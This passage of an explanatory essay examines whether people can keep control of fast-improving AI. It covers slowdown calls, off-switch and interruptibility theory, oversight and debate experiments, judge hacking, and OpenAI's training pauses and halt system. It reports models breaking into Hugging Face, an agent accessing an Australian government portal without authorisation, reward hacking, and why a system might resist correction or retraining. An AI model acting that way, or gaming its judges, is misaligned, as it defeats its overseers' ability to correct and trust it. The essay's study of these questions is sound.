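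Six days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a deliberate slowdown. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains that in 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models were too weak to act coherently on their own. He now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve safety. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also asked the companies to agree on a common pace.

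By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI's leaders proposed a flexible cap on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

### Using AI to supervise AI

A slowdown gives people more time to make AI safer, but they may need better AI to do it. Pachocki also makes this argument, pointing out that past progress on safety has depended on progress in AI generally. For example, developers could start checking a model's reasoning for bad intentions only once models began writing out their reasoning before answering. He wants to use increasingly automated research to find more such methods. He also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is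 that protecting computer systems against dangerous AI will require powerful, aligned AI.

Human supervision alone would probably fall behind if AI work grew a thousandfold, since the number of qualified people grows slowly. But if a tenth of all AI work went into checking the rest, checking would grow a thousandfold too. People would stay in charge by making fewer, larger decisions. OpenAI describes its current practice in roughly this way, with people setting research priorities and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

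The main uncertainty is whether AI would be as good at checking as at the work it checks. Pachocki acknowledges that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. Alignment is hard to measure, so it could fall behind even if developers gave it a constant share of the labour. He also reports that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

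Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument circular because it relies on more powerful AI to address the dangers of powerful AI. This might be harmless if each generation were trustworthy enough to check a slightly stronger one, but errors could accumulate. If every generation had a serious problem, each check had a 95% chance of catching it, and a single miss were enough to corrupt the later checks, the chance of getting through ten generations safely would be about 60%. Experiments are needed to determine how well weaker supervisors judge stronger models.

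### The case against imposed control

If the sceptics are right that growth will soon slow by itself, special controls may be unnecessary. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes a school of thought that regards AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet. On this view, change comes gradually enough for people to adapt, and ordinary policy works. OpenAI thought this was roughly right for the models of the time, and wanted few additional rules for most of them. But it doubted that typical regulation could do much if superintelligence arrived at unprecedented speed, and thought several governments would then have to coordinate closely.

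The argument from self-limiting growth works only if growth slows before AI is well past human ability, and even Thorstad allows for a short burst of progress.

Another objection is that restraint would help rivals. President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that in November 2026 he accepted that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration has still intervened at times, and Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

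A slowdown would also be expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. To illustrate the dilemma in the title, suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race, while a company that slows down alone gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each company then scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they slowed down together. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against an agreement that each side can verify, which the July letter asked governments to make possible.

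Other critics worry about who would gain power. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that acting on Amodei's fears would conveniently crush his competitors. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic ζητεί ανεξάρτητους ελέγχους και διεθνείς κανόνες για την ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, attributed some of the alarm about safety to commercial motives. Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, did not want a few companies to decide on safety in private.

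This concern is reasonable, because large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. But a commercial motive doesn't show that a warning is false, and Huang's company profits from the race. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Leaving safety to the companies has risks too. Homeland Security Newswire cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

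In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, aelkus argues that Wiener described an out-of-control machine from its designer's point of view, but the designer's intentions may not be good, and other people have to live with the machine. A company could have perfect control of its AI while everyone else had none. Limiting the technology therefore doesn't settle who should set the limits, and Delangue's objection would remain even if every safety method worked.

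### What a controller needs

The arguments above suggest five requirements for outside human control, whoever is in charge. People have to be able to see what a system is learning, be competent to judge it, and have both the time and the authority to act. The system also must not learn to avoid correction. Control can fail if any one of these is missing.

Wiener explained why control requires information by comparing paralysis, in which a patient can't move, with ataxia. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because no information comes back about the position of the limbs. Similarly, a working off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. OpenAI had complete authority over the models that broke into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests.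 People outside the companies have even less information, and Brundage (2026) finds that they lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

Competence is a separate requirement because people can see everything a system does without understanding it. A spectator can watch every move a chess program makes and have no idea why the moves are good. Dietterich therefore wanted people to understand new capabilities before devoting large resources to them. Using AI as a supervisor is mainly an attempt to supply this competence fast enough.

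Whether there is enough time to act depends on the speed of the whole response. Someone has to notice a problem, judge it, decide what to do and carry out the decision before the damage becomes irreversible. Speeding up one step helps little if another takes years. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a law takes two years and AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows 64-fold before the law takes effect. If it doubles every two months, it grows about 4,000-fold. A slowdown would give the same institutions more time to respond to each increase in ability.

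Authority means that someone can enforce a decision. Companies already have the right to stop their own training runs, but competition discourages them from using it. Amodei also wants governments to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Opponents of imposed control object mostly to the requirement of authority, since whoever holds it could abuse it.

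### When a machine should leave its off switch alone

A machine with no survival instinct can still have a reason to resist correction if it can achieve its objective only while running, because being switched off would make it fail. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this reason disappears.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The robot has only a probability estimate of U. It moves first and is designed to maximise value for the human. The outcomes are as follows.

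| Robot's choice | Human would allow the action | Human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and act | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π be the probability that the human allows the action, which can depend on U. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's estimate of U. The robot should leave the switch alone if Δ is positive.

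Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot puts the chance of +10 at 60%. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The incentive to wait is therefore 4, because the human's choice gives the robot information it did not have.

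The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident or the human makes more mistakes.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0% |

In this example the robot should wait only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's estimated chance of being wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

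They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as U rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has an incentive to wait only if it is uncertain and the human's choices depend on what is good. If the switch worked at random, π′ would be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting.

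This result is less reassuring for systems that come to judge better than people. A robot that does know better does no harm by ignoring the switch in this game. But a robot that is wrongly certain has the same incentive to ignore it, and that is when people most need the switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then choose badly and be of little use. As uncertainty increases, the robot's choices worsen faster when it has more actions to choose from.

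The model covers a single decision, and the human is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The model also starts with a robot that aims at what is good for the human, which no one knows how to guarantee in a large neural network.

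### Learning despite interruptions

Repeated interruptions can also distort what a system learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. If interrupted trips earn nothing, going outside earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The interruptions have changed the robot's task, although the person only meant to keep it dry.

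Orseau and Armstrong call a learning method safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns the behaviour that would be best without further interruptions. Whether a method has this property can depend on a small detail of how it learns. In their main example, each step of delay halves the value of a reward. A system can earn 0.9 at every step on a route where no one interrupts it, which is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. Another route earns 1 at every step and is worth 2, but passes through a place where a person may force the system to give up one step's reward. If this happens at least half the time, the second route is worth less than 1.75. A system that counts the interruptions as part of the task therefore takes the 0.9 route and avoids all further interruptions.

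Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, avoids this. It values an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, whether or not the system takes that next action. The first step on the better route is therefore worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, even if a person then intervenes. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the next action the system actually took. After an interruption the remaining value is at most 1, so the same step is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half the attempts end in interruption, the average is at most 1.75, and a system using Sarsa learns to take the 0.9 route.

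Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a simple change: when a person has forced an action, the update instead uses an action the system would have chosen itself. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. A system therefore doesn't necessarily learn to resist interruption just because it is intelligent.

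The proofs don't cover the way developers now train language models. Reinforcement learning for these models mostly uses policy-gradient methods, rather than methods like Q-learning and Sarsa that choose actions by comparing their estimated values. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-gradient methods could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups them with Sarsa as methods that are unsafe without modification but can sometimes be fixed with a simple change. Even for Q-learning and Sarsa, the guarantees hold only in the limit of endless learning, and only if the environment lets the system recover from any mistake and interruptions leave it enough freedom to explore.

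The original model has only one learner, while AI companies now run many agents together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents. But safe interruptibility is only part of what Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, calls corrigibility, which means that an advanced system lets its creators correct the mistakes they made in building it. Even if a system never learns from experience to avoid interruptions, it could still work out from its general knowledge that an interruption would prevent it from finishing a task.

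Neither model covers stopping or changing a training run, which is the correction that matters most for control over learning. The robot in the off-switch game risks losing one action, and the warehouse robot loses one trip. Retraining can change a system's aim, so a system with a fixed aim could have more reason to avoid retraining than a temporary shutdown. Until recently a model had little opportunity to affect its own training or that of its successors, but AI agents at OpenAI now launch and monitor training runs.

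## Whether human supervision can keep pace with what machines learn

Of the five requirements for outside human control, growth in AI most directly erodes time and competence. By the time a year-long review of a system ends, developers may have replaced that system with one whose work the reviewers can't judge.

### How far AI moves during a review

If ability doubles every D months and a review takes L months, ability grows by a factor of

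2^(L/D)

before the verdict arrives. For a 12-month review, the factor is 2 if ability doubles every year, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 4,096 if it doubles every month. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Monthly doubling is hypothetical.

The factor compares the newest system with the one under review, whose weights stay the same unless someone trains it further. Suppose reviewers start with a model that has a 10-hour time horizon, and horizons double every four months. When they finish a year later, the best models have an 80-hour horizon, so the factor is 8. The verdict still holds for the old model, and parts of it may apply to successors trained in similar ways. A horizon eight times as long doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous or eight times as hard to supervise. If developers have to wait for the verdict before they train a successor, the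 factor is 1, because horizons don't grow during the review.

Tests go out of date in the same way: METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its newly enlarged suite of tasks as nearly saturated.

### The least information that control needs

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that drift, has a precise result about how much information a controller needs. Take a system that follows

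Xₙ₊₁ = aXₙ + Zₙ − Uₙ

Here X is the distance from the target, a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows at each step, Z is a random disturbance and U is the controller's correction. The controller can't see X directly. At each step it receives one of M possible messages about it. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the smallest M that keeps the error under control is

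M = ⌊a⌋ + 1

where ⌊a⌋ is a rounded down to a whole number. If the amount of information can vary from step to step, the average can be as low as log₂ a bits. This is the data-rate theorem. The reason is that each step stretches the range of possible errors by a factor of a, while M messages can divide it into only M parts. The range shrinks only if M is greater than a.

Suppose a is 1.5, disturbances never exceed 1, and the error is known to lie between −10 and 10. One bit per step, giving the sign of the error, is enough to keep the error bounded. The controller pushes 7.5 units in the opposite direction, which leaves an error of at most 0.75 × 10 + 1 = 8.5. After another step the limit is about 7.4, and it eventually approaches 4. If a is 3, the range of possible errors triples at each step and one bit only halves it, so the possible error grows by at least half each time, whatever the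 controller does. Keeping the error bounded would then take four possible messages, or two bits, per step.

When several quantities drift at once, the minimum rate is the sum of log₂|λ| over the system's unstable eigenvalues λ, the growth factors with magnitude greater than 1.

As an analogy, suppose the difference between what AI does and what people want grew in proportion to AI's ability. If that ability doubled every four months and people reviewed the AI once a year, the difference would grow eightfold between reviews. Each review would then have to supply at least three bits of correction, but a pass-or-fail verdict supplies at most one. More frequent reviews or slower growth would reduce the correction needed from each review.

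The analogy fails in several ways. No one has shown that unwanted behaviour grows in proportion to ability, and no one can describe what a model is learning with a few numbers whose growth factors are known. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) treats even linear systems with uncertain growth factors as a separate problem. Training a neural network is also nonlinear, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding the state at a point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from anywhere are fundamentally different problems. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the messages are correct, whereas human supervisors can easily send plenty of bits, but their messages may contain errors.

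### When the overseer is weaker

Scalable oversight means methods by which people, usually helped by AI, judge work they could not judge alone. Experiments often use a weak AI model in place of the people. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. They gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is then

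p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_opponent − E_overseer)/400))

They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between models' answers. Then they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system with a general rating 400 points higher than its overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
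| Debate | Choose between two opposing answers | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

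These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one that then checks the next. Chains seem promising mainly for tasks where checking is much easier than deceiving. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched at equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. An overseer then has a 9% chance against a system 400 points stronger. Four steps of 100 points have a 36% chance each, but all four must succeed, so the overall chance falls below 2%. If the game instead gives overseers an 800-point advantage at equal ability, a single step against a system 800 points stronger succeeds half the time, while a chain of four 200-point steps succeeds 88% of the time.

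Engels and colleagues also define a half-life of control. If each round of oversight has a 5% chance of permanent failure, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 13.5 rounds. With one round per generation, that takes more than 13 years if generations arrive yearly, but just over a year if they arrive monthly.

The games are simple, and the researchers told the opponents to be deceptive instead of training them to be. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid working backdoors any better. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to real oversight, but they are a good reason not to assume a weaker overseer will usually be enough.

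### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak supervisor might still suffice if a stronger model could learn what the supervisor meant without copying its mistakes. Researchers measure this by the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), GPT-4 was the student, trained on labels from a weaker teacher at the level of GPT-2. The gap to recover is the difference between the teacher's score and the score the student reaches when trained on correct labels. If those scores are 60% and 90%, a student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training method encouraged it to make confident predictions. The approach worked poorly for reward models, which predict human preferences and are closer to how developers use human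 supervision in practice.

AI has since taken over part of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better methods. The task was to predict which chat answers people preferred, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

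The gain did not carry over to Anthropic's production training, where one of the agents' best methods improved a much larger model by half a point, which is within the noise. On other tasks, the agents found shortcuts that bypassed the teacher. One was to choose the most common answer to a mathematics problem, which was often correct.

Anthropic also reports that Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours, at finding fixes for alignment failures. For deception, automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, while the human researchers closed 20%. Both experiments suggest that AI can greatly speed up safety research when success is easy to measure. But Wen and colleagues could score their agents only because they had the correct labels, which people supervising a system beyond their own ability would not have.

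### When a model trains against its judge

An AI judge that grades a fixed set of answers well may do much worse in training, where models learn to exploit its weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with AI judges that didn't see the correct answers. In one case, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. Even the strongest Qwen judge accepted a solution whose only error was in the last step, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

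Debate is one possible remedy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on harder mathematics with a weaker judge. In ordinary training, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate, and the model's solutions eventually got worse too. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in ordinary training. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary training and direct reward.

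That accuracy stayed high after its peak matters more than the higher peak itself, because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. But the method worked only with a limit on the length of critiques, and Kenton and colleagues tested limits up to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

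Kenton and colleagues think the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own quality matters instead. Models tended to fool a judge less deeply if it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start. In one comparison, the less accurate judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner, even though it had the larger lead over its model. Wang tested only 12 pairings, too few to separate the explanations, and in 11 of them the judge was at least as large as the model. If Wang is right, better supervisors would help even if they never caught up with the systems they supervise.

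A critic also has to know more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, without training them. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those pairs the critic recognised errors better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once a critic was involved. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so long debates may be unnecessary.

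Adding more AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that errors in repeated judgements correlate at about 0.7 for one family of models and about 0.95 for another. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.7, nine judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent.

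### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that questioned 507 people about scientific and technological developments few of them knew well. Each person chose between two statements, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

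Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that hearing both sides protects people from a persuasive but wrong adviser, but weaker evidence that debate makes them reliable. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than guessing.

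Combining judgements helped. When groups voted after reading the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges added nothing to their gains from the debate.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Even before the debate, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than people were after it. An earlier trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did. With debate, people judged 70.1% of disputed factual claims correctly, while AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds judged 78.5% correctly.

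### How well people catch a machine's errors

If AI is usually the better judge, people add most by catching the cases it gets wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people judged 75.1% of them correctly, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

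Combined accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI showed people search results and quotations, but people relied on the AI too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. As people gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the kinds of assistance that most strongly steered them toward an answer made them less accurate.

A broader test was less encouraging. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people to 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the questions used for the main comparison, the majority vote of people was right 49.9% of the time, while GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time. The best combination of people and the model reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

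People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right only about 78% of the time. The AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions, and on deception it was no better than chance. This is a serious problem for oversight because people can't check everything and need to know where to look.

People over-relied on the AI here too. When the AI was unsure of an answer, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's own answer was correct. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. People with this help did about as well as the AI alone, mostly by adopting its correct answers.

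The participants in both studies were not specialists, and experts would probably catch more errors. In one set of deception questions, people were better than the AI at recognising social manipulation but worse at recognising technical threats. Human oversight could therefore be valuable even where AI is more accurate on average, but only if someone can identify which cases people should examine.

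### When a checker replaces understanding

In some fields, people can supervise work they don't understand. A machine-checked proof consists of small steps that a program checks against fixed rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the program and agrees that the theorem is stated as intended can accept a proof of a million lines without reading it. The supervisor doesn't have to become more competent as the prover improves, and the check usually doesn't take long.

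The same method works for software, where a proof can show that code has a certain security property. The main obstacle has been labour. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took about 20 person-years. AI systems already write machine-checked proofs in mathematics. If they can do the same for large amounts of software, this kind of supervision will get easier as AI becomes more capable.

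A proof about a program, like any proof in mathematics, covers only what its statement specifies. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, and it doesn't show that the program does what its users want. If a model wrote the program, the proof covers the code but not what the model learned in training.

Most of what models learn has no formal specification. No one knows how to write a formal statement that is true exactly when a summary is fair, a research direction is promising or a model is honest about its intentions. Yang and colleagues note that people's judgements become more expensive as models' reasoning gets longer and tasks involve more steps.

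Another weakness of checking only final answers is that a model can get them right without using the ability the problem was meant to test. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives the example of bisection, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. A model can use bisection to correctly solve a problem designed to test mathematical analysis without doing any analysis. Training that rewards only the final answer reinforces this shortcut as strongly as the analysis. Three AI judges asked to find such shortcuts in 300 solutions disagreed considerably, with two flagging about 26% of the solutions and the third flagging 46%. The judges also tended to miss shortcuts in problems they couldn't solve.

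## Whether outsiders can see, slow or stop a training run

Competent outside evaluators can control an AI system only if they can examine it and someone has to act on their findings. By the end of 2026, a few outside groups could examine unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, on terms negotiated with the companies. None of these groups could order a company to stop a training run.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

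OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release had stopped for two weeks, and the largest planned run remained on hold while staff tested models' behaviour in smaller runs. OpenAI cited the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability defined in its safety policy.

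OpenAI also changed how it monitors models during training. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates, and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computation as the model activity it covers. It still depends partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect their real goals, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

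A month later the procedure failed. On 20 September a model in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions while trying to identify the author of a blog post. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left staff confused about whether to stop it. If the alert was in the most serious class, the August rule called for a pause within about 45 minutes of the breach.

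OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* gives the restart date as 1 October. OpenAI now trains them using stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. The company also had AI agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection.

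OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that the company announced in November. Every research job that needs output from a model gets an identification number. The software that runs the model checks this number with Control Room before producing any output, and produces none if someone has cancelled the job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system doesn't rely on the job's own code to stop the job, and that it blocks all requests if Control Room fails. Model output ends at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop.

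This fixes the part of the September failure that engineering can fix. But if an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take another 30 to decide, the halt is only about 1% of the total response time. Blocking a model's output also stops reinforcement learning, but developers would need another way to stop pre-training, which uses existing text.

OpenAI makes all of these decisions itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

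People outside OpenAI may learn of a problem only when the company tells them. On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for medical services. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and informed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Being able to halt the agent in 35 seconds wouldn't have helped during the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the access.

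### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic gives one outside group, METR, much closer access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question those redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

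Most evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

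Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. METR's terms are an improvement on what the companies were reportedly asking for ten days earlier, but they were negotiated, and a later negotiation could give the companies more control.

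ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training.

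OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say these agreements don't provide it. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

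*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces Apollo's publication terms, which show how much outsiders' access to findings depends on details. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This last provision is valuable because readers can at least see where there is a gap.

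Time is another limit. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI on site for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers', according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's team of six will have four months. That allows a much more thorough study, but OpenAI may well have newer models by the end of it.

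Mother Jones argues that a review isn't independent if the company decides much of what the reviewers can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the companies give it access to models and tokens for its research. An evaluator funded this way doesn't depend on a company for income, but it still needs the company's permission to get access.

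### What outside reviews have changed

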